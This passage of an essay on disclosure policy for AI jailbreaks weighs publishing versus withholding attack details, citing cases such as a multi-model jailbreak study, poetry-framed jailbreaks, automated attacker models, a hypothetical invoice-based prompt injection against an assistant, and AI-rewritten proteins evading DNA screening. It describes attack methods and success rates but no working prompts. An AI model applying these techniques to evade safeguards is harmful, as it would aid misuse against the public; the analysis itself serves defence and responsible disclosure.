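In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) make a similar case for publishing tools that search for weaknesses. They released open-source software that runs automated attacks on AI systems. They accept that attackers can use it too, but they argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. They also ask people who find a vulnerability with AVISE to notify the vendor well before publishing it. This combines the two traditions, with full disclosure for the tool and coordinated disclosure for each new finding.

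Their experiment is a good reason to publish a tool and not just a collection of old prompts. They ran 25 versions of an already published jailbreak against nine openly available models. With the prompts used as written, only 19 of 225 attempts produced harmful answers by the researchers' own reading, mainly because the conversations drifted from the script. When a second model adapted the wording to each conversation, the number rose to 108. A developer who tried only the published prompts might have decided that its model was fairly safe.

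The models also differed widely in the tests. One gave harmful answers in 21 of its 25 adapted attempts and another in only two. Schneier wants buyers to have this kind of information.

The prediction about stagnation is harder to assess because Lempinen and colleagues offer no evidence for it. Large AI companies can build attack tools privately, so a norm against publishing would probably hurt small developers and academics most. That still seems a substantial harm, since they are least able to replace the published tools.

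### From a software bug to a prompt that anyone can paste

Schneier's point about pressure applies to a jailbreak at least as well as to a software bug. A reporter can type a prompt into a chatbot and see the result, so the company would struggle to call the weakness theoretical. Finders also have little alternative to publishing when an AI vendor has no public channel for reports.

It is less clear that attackers already know the attack. Schneier's claim about software concerns hackers who are adept at finding flaws and can do a lot of damage without help from a publication. Zou and colleagues made a similar claim about dedicated teams. But a finder who publishes a jailbreak as a ready-made prompt also gives it to people who could never have discovered it. If the prompt uses a trick that thousands of people already share, publishing it adds very little. If experts needed weeks to find it,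 another expert team could find it too, but that doesn't show that everyone else who might paste it could. How much publication increases attacks in practice is a separate question, and the evidence on software exploits is relevant to it.

Some working prompts may be useful to attackers for less time than a software exploit, at least where the company running the chatbot knows how to recognise them. The company can block a published string for every user at once. When a company patches software that people install themselves, attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who hasn't updated. Models that people have downloaded have the same problem, because the developer can't recall the old copies.

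The claim that publication helps users protect themselves mostly fails for jailbreaks. Someone who learns of a browser bug can switch browsers or turn off a feature. But a jailbreak may endanger a stranger whom the attacker intends to defraud or hurt, and a copy of the prompt wouldn't protect that person. Prompt injection is more like the browser bug, because a firm that uses Deskhand could run the researcher's invoice file on a test copy to see whether its own settings stop the attack. But a level 2 description would already tell the firm enough to take precautions.

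The benefit to research carries over well to AI, because defences against these attacks depend heavily on testing. But that is a reason to get working attacks to people who build and test defences, and public release is only one way to do so.

The case also depends on how much harm a successful attack can do. In 2023 Fredrikson said that the direct harms from making a chatbot produce objectionable text "may not be especially severe", and Zou and colleagues relied on a similar judgement. That judgement is much harder to defend for a jailbreak like Barton-Cooper's, which came with evidence of chemical-weapon instructions. By the same reasoning, the finder of such a jailbreak might well decide to keep the prompt private.

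## The case for publishing the finding and withholding the attack

In September 2026, about a year after writing his prompt, Barton-Cooper published a long account of what it could do, with results for 23 models from seven developers, but kept the prompt's wording private. The argument for this kind of disclosure is that the public needs to know that a safeguard fails and how badly, and can learn both without being given the means to defeat it. On the six-level scale, the finder publishes a description (level 2), perhaps with measurements and redacted examples (level 4), and sends the working attack (level 5) only to people who can fix the problem.

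Publishing the finding without the attack works if different readers need different things. Suppose the researcher who attacked Deskhand reported that it had approved 18 of her 20 test invoices. A customer could decide from that result to put a person back in charge of payments, and having the invoice files would probably not change the decision. Deskhand's developer does need the files, but the researcher can send them privately.

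Schneier recounts that software companies used to dismiss flaws as theoretical when researchers left out the details, and AI companies could do the same. Supporters of withholding can reply that a failure rate measured across many models is harder to dismiss than a bare claim that a flaw exists, although outsiders still have to trust whoever measured it.

### Dangerous data and dangerous ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this debate much of its vocabulary. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Three of his types matter most for disclosure:

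- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable developer may need only the idea, and sometimes just the news that something is possible.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a warning about the most potent ones shortens the search.

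A jailbreak prompt is a data hazard, and withholding it deals with that hazard well but does nothing about the other two. Attackers still learn from the published finding that an attack exists, roughly what kind it is, and which products it works on. So the case for withholding the attack is strongest when most of the danger is in its details rather than in the idea behind it.

Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer from them that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He catalogued risks and explicitly did not try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his paper is useful for describing a disclosure decision but doesn't settle it.

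### The bird flu papers

In 2011 a US advisory board tried to have the findings of two papers on H5N1 bird flu published without the methods, but it reversed its position within four months. H5N1 rarely infects people, but according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, it had killed more than half of those it had infected. The papers, one by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, described altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans.

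The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers before publication. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that it voted unanimously against publishing either in full. Under the alternative in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the journals would publish the general conclusions without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication", and the US government would set up secure access to those details for people with a legitimate need. The recommendation was not binding. The board's main worry was bioterrorism, but Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

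Publishing the H5N1 finding without the list of mutations seemed sensible. Health officials needed to know that the virus could adapt to spread among mammals, and only someone repeating the experiment would need the list.

The board met again in March 2012 to consider revised versions. It now recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, unanimously, and Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications, by 12 votes to 6. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives reasons of quite different kinds:

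- The papers looked less dangerous. After clarifications from the researchers, most members concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
- The details looked more useful. New field data suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help surveillance teams recognise a dangerous strain and help officials choose vaccines.
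- Withholding had diplomatic costs. Pandemic preparation depends on countries sharing information, and other countries might have seen the United States as keeping back something that could protect them.

There was also no secure channel for sharing the withheld details. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency would take on the job. The board called for such a mechanism in March, three months after the government had said it was working on one.

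The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's data would directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time before it spread. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) sided with the majority, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

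The reversal is weaker evidence against withholding than it might seem. Even in March, the majority said that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible. The board had changed its view of which details were dangerous, but it still thought some were. Its first decision did, however, wrongly assume that defenders needed only the conclusion, and AI researchers could easily make the same mistake.

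Jailbreak details are easier to share privately than flu research. Only a handful of companies can repair the safeguards on the leading commercial chatbots, and the finder can write to each of them, whereas laboratories all over the world watch for new flu strains. But the finder often decides alone how much to publish, while NSABB had 18 voting members, a classified briefing and the researchers present.

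### What Barton-Cooper published

Barton-Cooper found his jailbreak by accident. In August 2025 he was working on ways to detect misbehaving AI agents at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could repurpose a prompt he had written for the project. Turning it into a reliable jailbreak for one model took two or three hours. After about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models, without adjusting it for each one. He later learned that other researchers had already published every technique in it, so the new finding was that the combination still worked on models.

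For the published tests, he used 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. He sent each model every request twice, once directly and once inside the jailbreak. Where he could, he repeated this with the model's reasoning switched on, so that it worked through the request before answering. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, and he counted only a score of 1 as a success.

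The table gives the share of the 179 requests on which the jailbreak succeeded, for developers whose older and newer models he tested.

| Developer | Older model | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4%, or 23.5% with reasoning | Kimi K3: about 20%, or 0% with reasoning |
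| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 96% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: much lower, with several full successes when reasoning was off |

Other developers' results varied just as much. Every DeepSeek model he tried failed almost completely. Grok 4 had been among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025, but Grok models resisted much better in later tests, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer. SpaceXAI had sent an automated reply to his report and may have acted on it, though nobody has confirmed this.

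These figures are useful without the prompt. A buyer can see that some companies block an attack that others let through, and a regulator can see that blocking it is possible. But each figure comes from a single run, and a score of 0% shows only that a model resists this one prompt. Barton-Cooper had been reporting the jailbreak privately since September 2025, so a developer could have trained its newer models to recognise it without making them much safer in general.

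His account of how the prompt works is more guarded. He removed one part at a time and remeasured the success rate on some of the older models, but he identifies the parts only as components 1 to 6. Without component 1, the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47% of the requests. Removing component 6 made no difference, which surprised him. Removing any of the others changed the success rate on at least one model.

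Readers can learn from the published finding that the jailbreak doesn't depend on a single trick, and that a filter aimed at one part would protect some models far better than others. This is useful to anyone who thinks blocking the latest published trick is enough. But readers can't learn what to filter for. A developer who wants to block component 1 has to ask Barton-Cooper for the private report he offers to AI companies and to government institutes that test AI. An attacker who already had the prompt would learn how to shorten it, but any other attacker would still have to work out the six components.

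Attackers have more to go on than the numbers, because elsewhere he named the broad families of published techniques that the prompt draws on, though he didn't say how they fit together. He worried that this might be enough for someone to reconstruct a similar attack, and at least one other person had already built one independently. He also published excerpts from the models' answers with the quantities and procedures removed. One answer ran to more than 17,000 words, which makes it difficult to argue that the model had merely failed to refuse.

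Naming the vulnerable models was a risk, as Barton-Cooper acknowledged. It puts pressure on their developers, but it also shows attackers where to start. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and redacting the prompt doesn't reduce it. I expect the harm to be fairly small, since anyone who has a jailbreak can try it on a dozen chatbots in an afternoon, while customers and regulators have no comparable way to find out which developers have fallen behind.

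### When the idea is most of the attack

Withholding the prompt achieves less when a description already gives readers most of the attack. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that models often answer a harmful request if it is written as a poem. The researchers wrote 20 such poems and tried them on 25 models from nine companies. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe, ranging from all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for GPT-5 nano.

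The researchers published the success rate for every model and for each of the 20 kinds of request, but withheld the poems. They instead printed a harmless verse about a baker that uses the same structure to request a cake recipe. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, they told WIRED that the real verse was too dangerous to share and that producing it is "probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious".

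That remark supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. If the poems are easy to write, hiding 20 of them protects very little when the method is in the paper's title. The researchers also had an AI model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. The attack therefore doesn't need a gifted poet. The handwritten poems did better, but they made different requests, so the comparison is rough. Withholding them was still sensible, because other readers lost little and some of the poems concerned weapons, but it shouldn't count as having contained the attack.

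The researchers could have withheld more by announcing only that a change of writing style defeats many safeguards. Attackers would then have had to guess which style, but so would people who test models professionally. The researchers also had little reason to think that waiting would produce a fix. They alerted all the companies before publishing, and only Anthropic replied, according to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

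Details withheld from a paper also have to stay out of later press coverage. By May 2026 the researchers had tricked 31 systems, and The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprint of a New York Times article, included a line of adversarial verse. One line without its request probably doesn't help anyone much, but the original paper had left out that kind of material.

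### Withholding the prompts and releasing the machine

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) chose differently what to publish and what to withhold. He trained an AI model to attack other models over conversations of up to ten rounds, and tried it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. He ran one conversation for each combination of model and goal, so he rightly says that the results are not stable properties of any model.

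He withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of his five goals. Researchers who want to repeat the work can ask him for the full materials, and he offers summaries of the two missing goals to "verified AI safety researchers". But he presents the attacking model as part of the open-source release, along with the rest of the testing software. Withholding the prompts therefore mostly stops people who would copy and paste them, as with the attack strings that Zou and colleagues held back in 2023.

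His decision not to notify any of the three companies is harder to defend. He reasoned that the techniques were widely known and that he had found no new technical vulnerability. Yet he withheld the exact prompts because they could give attackers practical help. If the wording matters enough to keep from the public, it would also have helped the companies whose models it defeated, and sending it to them would have taken very little effort.

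### A test for each piece of information

Both of these cases suggest that "finding" and "attack" are poor categories for deciding what to release. A finding can give away the attack, as it did with the poems, and some technical details are harmless. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) are researchers at MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, they propose the better question of whether a piece of information only shows that a weakness exists or "materially" lowers the skill, work or resources an attacker would need. They would also consider how severe the weakness is, whether it carries over to other models, how easily attackers could use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it.

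One benchmark applies a set of known jailbreaks to eight openly available models. Across all eight, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% to about 19% under attack. The researchers published an overall grade for each model, along with results for each type of attack and harm, averaged across models. They withheld the prompts, the code and even the names of the specific attacks.

Maple and colleagues also withheld the results for each model broken down by type of harm, which Barton-Cooper published. He reported, for example, that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of 29 cyberattack requests with its reasoning off. Maple and colleagues withheld theirs partly because their automatic scoring still makes too many mistakes, and they think results this sensitive should come with margins of error. They expect to publish them later for most types of harm. For weapons capable of mass casualties,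 they expect never to publish more than averages across all models, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and specialised knowledge is what attackers lack.

MLCommons reached a different decision on child sexual exploitation, which received equally close scrutiny. It plans to release results for individual models because child-safety experts told the researchers that these would help organisations that respond to abuse. It reached this decision by considering who would use the information, and would not have reached it from severity alone.

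The four releases compare as follows.

| Release | Results published | What it reveals about the attack | Main things withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper | By model, with some results by type of harm | Broad families of technique; six numbered components | The prompt and what each component is |
| Bisconti and colleagues | By model and by kind of request | The general method, with a harmless example | The 20 poems |
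| Owiredu-Ashley | By model and conversation | General approaches, plus software for generating attacks | The attack prompts and two of the five goals |
| Maple and colleagues | Overall grades by model; other results averaged across models | Broad categories of attack | The prompts, code, specific attacks and each model's results by type of harm |

The weak point of the MLCommons test is that the researchers don't define "materially". To handle doubt, they treat every publication as irreversible and judge it by its worst realistic harm. This is reasonable for weapons, but as a general rule it leans too far towards secrecy, because delay can also do irreversible harm. For example, a fuller report in September doesn't help someone who was defrauded with the help of a chatbot in March.

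Maple and colleagues have a second reason for secrecy, which would apply even if the prompts were harmless. Developers could train their models to refuse the published prompts, which would improve the models' grades without making them safer. Maple and colleagues would therefore tell developers about the general failure (level 3) but withhold the test prompts from them as well as from the public. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, by contrast, the developer is the one party sure to receive the working attack. Because a benchmark must stay secret to remain a fair test, a developer may learn that its model failed but still need someone else to show it how the failure occurs.

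### Withholding as the only precaution

The objection that should most trouble supporters of withholding is that it is easy. A researcher who publishes only results avoids the work of cleaning up code for release, and can call this responsible. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers that introduced AI agents able to break into computer systems. Half released their code or attack prompts. Only four papers (7%) said that they had withheld or restricted code for security reasons, and another 23 didn't mention whether the code was available.

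In the papers that withheld their materials, Happe and Cito found no other concrete protective step. Of these papers, 44% discussed misuse, compared with 70% of those that released something, and they were also less likely to offer defenders even general advice. Nine of the 54 papers used techniques to bypass a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer.

The review covers what researchers wrote down, so it may miss precautions they never mentioned, and the differences involve small numbers. Still, the pattern makes it hard to treat a missing prompt as evidence that anyone weighed the risks. USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, now requires authors to list their mitigations or the risks they left unaddressed. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of the new rules by describing harms without preventing any. They want the rules to ask directly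 about release decisions and help for defenders.

Withholding is much easier to justify when the finder has done that other work. Barton-Cooper reported his jailbreak wherever he could find a way to, and published advice that anyone can follow without seeing the prompt. He told developers to test their safeguards against combinations of known jailbreaks, and to use separate filters as well as training the model to refuse. An afternoon's worth of changes had turned his own tool into a jailbreak, and he asked other safety researchers to check, before releasing a tool, how many changes it would take to do the same.

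## The case for giving different readers different detail

A developer may need the working attack and a customer only a warning, but other readers need something in between. Competitors may have the same weakness in their products, security firms may be able to block the attack before the developer fixes it, and researchers may want to check the result. If the finder publishes one version for everyone, it will give these readers too little detail or attackers too much. Under tiered access, the finder instead gives different readers different levels of detail.

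Other fields already give different people different levels of access to sensitive material. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven tiers of access to data about human subjects, each with more requirements than the last, and argues that dividing data into only public and restricted is no longer enough.

### What a tiered release has to settle

The finder has to decide what each version contains, who may read it, what readers promise in return, and when the restrictions end. The researcher who found Deskhand's weakness might arrange her release like this.

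| Reader | What they receive | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Deskhand's developer | The invoice file, version and settings (level 5) | To work on a fix |
| Makers of similar assistants | The mechanism (level 3), and the file if their product handles invoices the same way | To test only their own products and pass nothing on |
| Security firms that scan customers' documents | The mechanism (level 3) | To keep it private until the agreed date |
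| Customers and the public | A description (level 2) | Nothing |

The tiers would start to merge once Deskhand's developer releases the fix. After customers have had 30 days to install it, she could publish the mechanism for everyone and restrict only the invoice file until the other makers have fixed their assistants.

The researcher also has to vet the readers. She can probably identify Deskhand's main rivals, but if a small security firm she has never heard of asks for the mechanism, she has to find out whether the firm is real and has customers to protect. An unpaid researcher may not have time for this, and she can't take the file back if she makes a mistake.

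Even honest readers can leak a working attack, and the risk grows with the number of people who have it. For illustration, if each of 40 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. This is a reason to share the attack with few people before there is a fix. A larger group can receive it afterwards, when a leak would do less harm.

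### The proteins that screening software missed

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite hazardous proteins so that the software often failed to recognise them. The weakness was in the screening software, but the researchers faced the same decision about how much detail to publish as someone who finds a jailbreak in an AI model, and they explained their reasoning unusually fully.

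The researchers started with variants of a single toxin. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of these got past screening at two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The team then extended the test to 72 hazardous proteins and, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, more than 75,000 variants. Results varied between screening tools, and some flagged hardly any of the variants that seemed most likely to work. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that after the software's makers patched it, each version missed just a few percent.

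These results depend on computer predictions of which variants would still be harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out to WBHM that the team had not made any of the proteins. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite later laboratory work on harmless proteins as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce variants that both work and get past the patched software. The original weakness may therefore have been less dangerous than the screening results suggested, but nobody could have relied on that in 2023.

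The researchers widened the circle of readers in stages.

1. In autumn 2023, Horvitz and Wittmann found the weakness while preparing a case study for a workshop. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies tested their screening, and the two researchers then showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. According to The Tech (2025), Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, told them that they probably shouldn't distribute it.
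2. For ten months, they worked confidentially with DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and others to test the software and write patches.
3. Around July 2024, they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. Members learned of the weakness together with the details of the patch and where to get it.
4. In December 2024, they posted a public preprint that left out the more sensitive details.
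5. In October 2025, the *Science* paper restored much of what the preprint had left out.

The third step is the most worth copying. By the time dozens of competing companies heard about the weakness, each of them could fix it. A leak at that point would have endangered only the companies that were slow to update, rather than all of them, as it would have ten months earlier.

Peer reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the details that the researchers had withheld from the preprint, even though the manuscript explained why they were missing. Outside experts gave conflicting advice. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and some urged restraint.

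### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, agreed to hold the sensitive material and decide who may see it. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, described three tiers on the Microsoft Research podcast:

- the rewritten protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of whether the screening software caught them
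- the code that produced them

The authors asked how much each of these would help someone who could already assemble the same process from free tools. Alexanian thought the sequences alone might make an attacker's life "a bit easier", and that adding the screening results might make it "quite a bit easier". The MLCommons researchers similarly asked whether a detail materially reduces an attacker's work. Comparing against free tools led the authors to publish more than they otherwise would have, because they could release anything that gave an attacker no real advantage.

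An applicant gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and the applicant signs an agreement that includes a non-disclosure clause. Alexanian said that the group based this process on the checks DNA manufacturers already make on their customers, and that most people with a legitimate reason should get access.

Any rule based on affiliation risks excluding capable people who work alone. IBBIS deals with this by accepting a good explanation from applicants without a recognisable institution. It also sends rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to respond. This is a sensible safeguard, although applicants still have to persuade the organisation that rejected them.

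This is roughly the service that the US advisory board on bird flu research lacked in 2012. IBBIS could take on the job partly because Microsoft paid for it. Microsoft Research describes an endowment to fund storing and sharing the material permanently, and a plan to transfer it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. It could be a concern that a company is paying the gatekeeper for its own research, though an endowment gives Microsoft less influence than a grant it could decline to renew.

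Few people who find jailbreaks could fund anything similar, but they may not need to. A prompt doesn't need a permanent guardian once the only models it works on are out of use. A shared service that handled many findings for a year or two each would probably be more useful to them than an endowment for each finding.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, but its rules are clearer about who gets access than about when to declassify. The risk might fall as more companies install the patch, or rise as protein-design tools improve. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the consortium, wants a study like this one every six months because the tools in the original were already two years old. Each repeat would also be a good time to reconsider what needs to stay restricted.

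Most of the evidence for the system comes from statements its designers made when it opened. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for managing an information hazard, and Alexanian called the system a pilot. The designers used it again in July 2026, when Wittmann and colleagues withheld the supplementary data from their follow-up study and directed readers to IBBIS. Figures on how many people had applied, how many IBBIS had refused and how long applicants had waited would be much better evidence of whether it works.

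Giving different readers different detail will probably also be harder with jailbreaks, for two reasons. First, a leaked jailbreak works as soon as a reader pastes it in, although an AI company can at least block it on the models it hosts. A leaked protein sequence can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein, which gives a DNA manufacturer a chance to refuse the order. Second, there may be far fewer attackers in biology. Diggans told WBHM that the number of people really trying to misuse biotechnology "may be very close to zero", and that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Many more people want to get past a chatbot's safeguards, if only because it is much easier to try.

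### Two schemes for AI research

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that progress in assessing AI risks depends partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure". Two other papers are more specific about which readers should get which details.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for safety research that involves dangerous or commercially confidential material.

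| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law permits, testing software and overall results |
| L1: public with redactions | The same kind of material without dangerous prompts, attack details or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), plus a recorded reason |
| L2: controlled access | The sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions on its use |
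| L3: delayed release | A statement now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and the material itself once the risk falls or protections exist |

Navaie compares giving different readers different detail to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. Outsiders can then examine the evidence for a safety claim without receiving every detail behind it. They seem to need more opportunities to do so, since none of the ten AI alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim.

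The word "ladder" is a little misleading because a finder could use L1, L2 and L3 together. L1 reduces the detail, L2 limits the readers and L3 sets a time for release. Deskhand's researcher might publish a picture of the invoice with the hidden line blacked out, send the file to vetted testers, and promise to release it to everyone in a year. The levels are more useful as a set of options than as a ranking from open to closed. L0 is the most open level, so the numbers also run in the opposite direction from the six-level scale.

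The more valuable part of the proposal is its rules for ending restrictions. Researchers who want to withhold something must write down who could misuse it and in what way, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level they have chosen, and a date or condition for reconsidering. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records the type of material withheld and the review date, and anyone can object if the restriction outlasts that date. Researchers therefore have to justify secrecy again from time to time, which is a stronger rule than a general intention to declassify.

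This would take a lot of work. The smallest committee Navaie allows has the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. That seems proportionate for a method of attacking every major chatbot, but excessive for a single prompt that a developer will soon block. Navaie tested the scoring system in the wider proposal on eight existing papers and found good agreement between raters, but this doesn't show that the committees would make good decisions.

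Schwarz (2025) took a much simpler approach to his own findings in *Unvalidated Trust*. He catalogued 41 patterns of weakness in systems built on language models and divided the supporting material into two sets.

- The public set has a description of the tests, sanitised prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what he removed.
- The restricted set has the full transcripts. Affected AI companies can use them to make repairs and test later versions, and peer reviewers can use them to verify the work. Neither group may redistribute them.

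Where a model had written something close to harmful code, Schwarz replaced the working parts with placeholders and kept the structure. The public set is therefore roughly a redacted example (level 4), and the restricted set contains the working attacks (level 5). He can also give the recipients a hash commitment so they can confirm that they all received the same archive.

One researcher can run a two-set system without a committee or an endowment, because AI companies and journals are easy to identify. But nobody else has a regular way to get access. A university group that wanted the transcripts to build a better filter would be neither an affected company nor a reviewer, and Schwarz says that access outside those channels is "not automatically granted or advertised". IBBIS would at least consider the group's application. The two-set system also depends on one person, with no obvious successor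 if he stops answering requests.

### Three channels that already exist

A finder doesn't always have to design her own tiers, because several organisations already pass sensitive details to selected readers. Each organisation uses its own criteria to select them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This kind of sharing suits jailbreaks well because it could save a finder from reporting the same prompt to each company. Vetting is also easy with six members who all know one another. But the announcement specified only the kinds of information members would share, not the level of detail, so a member could send the others either a working prompt or a vague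 warning.

The Forum's membership also leaves out many companies that need the information. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on models from Moonshot AI and SpaceXAI, neither of which belonged to the Forum when it announced the agreement. If a finder told only a Forum member and relied on it to pass on the news, some of the most vulnerable developers might never hear about the attack.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program does something similar for ordinary software. Since 2008, Microsoft has given approved security firms details of flaws in its products before the public gets a patch, so that the firms can prepare to detect attacks. Members sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member for breaking its agreement.

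The programme is the clearest example of an organisation changing its tiers after a suspected leak. In July 2025, hackers attacked customers who ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and news reports said Microsoft was investigating whether the hackers had learned of the flaws through the programme. In August, Microsoft reportedly stopped giving advance code demonstrating a working attack (level 5 on the six-level scale) to firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. These firms would instead get a general written description (level 2) at the same time as the patch.

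The reports did not establish that any member had leaked, so Microsoft may have penalised firms that had done nothing wrong. Their customers could be harmed too, since the firms now have less time and information to protect them. Still, a firm can't keep a promise of confidentiality if the law requires it to tell someone else. It makes sense to consider which promises a reader can keep, as well as whether the reader seems trustworthy.

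0DIN, a programme that Mozilla launched in 2024 to pay people for finding flaws in AI models, sells access to the details. In August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones (about 89% of the total). It offered paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that AI vendors use for repairs. A typical public entry has a sentence on the type of trick, a severity rating and a score, but no prompt. This is a description (level 2), though it sometimes reveals part of the mechanism.

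The payments could cover the cost of vetting and reward finders, who often can't earn a bounty for a jailbreak. But a customer's ability to pay doesn't show that it will use a report for defence. The arrangement's safety depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers, and strict checks reduce its revenue. A small charity that runs a chatbot may need the report as much as a bank does but be unable to afford it.

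The table compares these channels with the arrangements that researchers made for their own work.

| Arrangement | Who gets the fuller detail | What they get | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS | Researchers whom its committee approves | Sequences, screening results or code, depending on the tier | The published papers |
| Schwarz | Affected AI companies and peer reviewers | Full transcripts | Sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures |
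| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Information on vulnerabilities, with no announced level of detail | Whatever members choose to publish |
| Microsoft's programme | Approved security firms | Details before the patch, or a description with the patch for some firms | The usual public advisory |
| 0DIN | AI vendors and paying customers | Full reports | Short descriptions of some reports |

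Selling early access also gives the seller a reason to delay full publication. Customers pay 0DIN for reports that other people can't read, so each report loses value to 0DIN once it is published. By contrast, IBBIS gains nothing by keeping material restricted after the danger has passed, and Microsoft's early warnings lose most of their purpose once the patch is out. Setting a publication date when a report arrives, and extending it only for a stated safety reason, would remove much of the incentive to delay while still letting 0DIN sell a head start.

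## Can attackers work out what was left out?

All of these arrangements assume that people without access can't easily work out what the finder withheld. Withholding a working attack could keep most attackers away until there is a fix if an expert would need several weeks to rebuild it. But if an attacker can rebuild it from the public description in ten minutes, withholding it hardly slows them down, and honest researchers who can't get access lose the most.

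### A simple model of what detail adds

Suppose N people are interested in carrying out an attack, and S(c) is the share of them who can spend at least c on it, in hours or in money. The attack costs c1 with the detail and c0 without it. Publishing the detail then increases the number of capable attackers by:

N × [S(c1) − S(c0)]

For example, suppose 1,000 people want to cheat firms that use Deskhand. With the researcher's invoice file, the attack takes an hour, which 60% of them can spare. Working it out from her description takes forty hours, which only 5% can spare. Publishing the file therefore adds 1,000 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 550 capable attackers. If an AI model cuts the forty hours to two, which 50% can spare, publishing the file adds only 100.

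| Time needed without the file | Capable attackers without the file | Capable attackers with the file | Added by publishing it |
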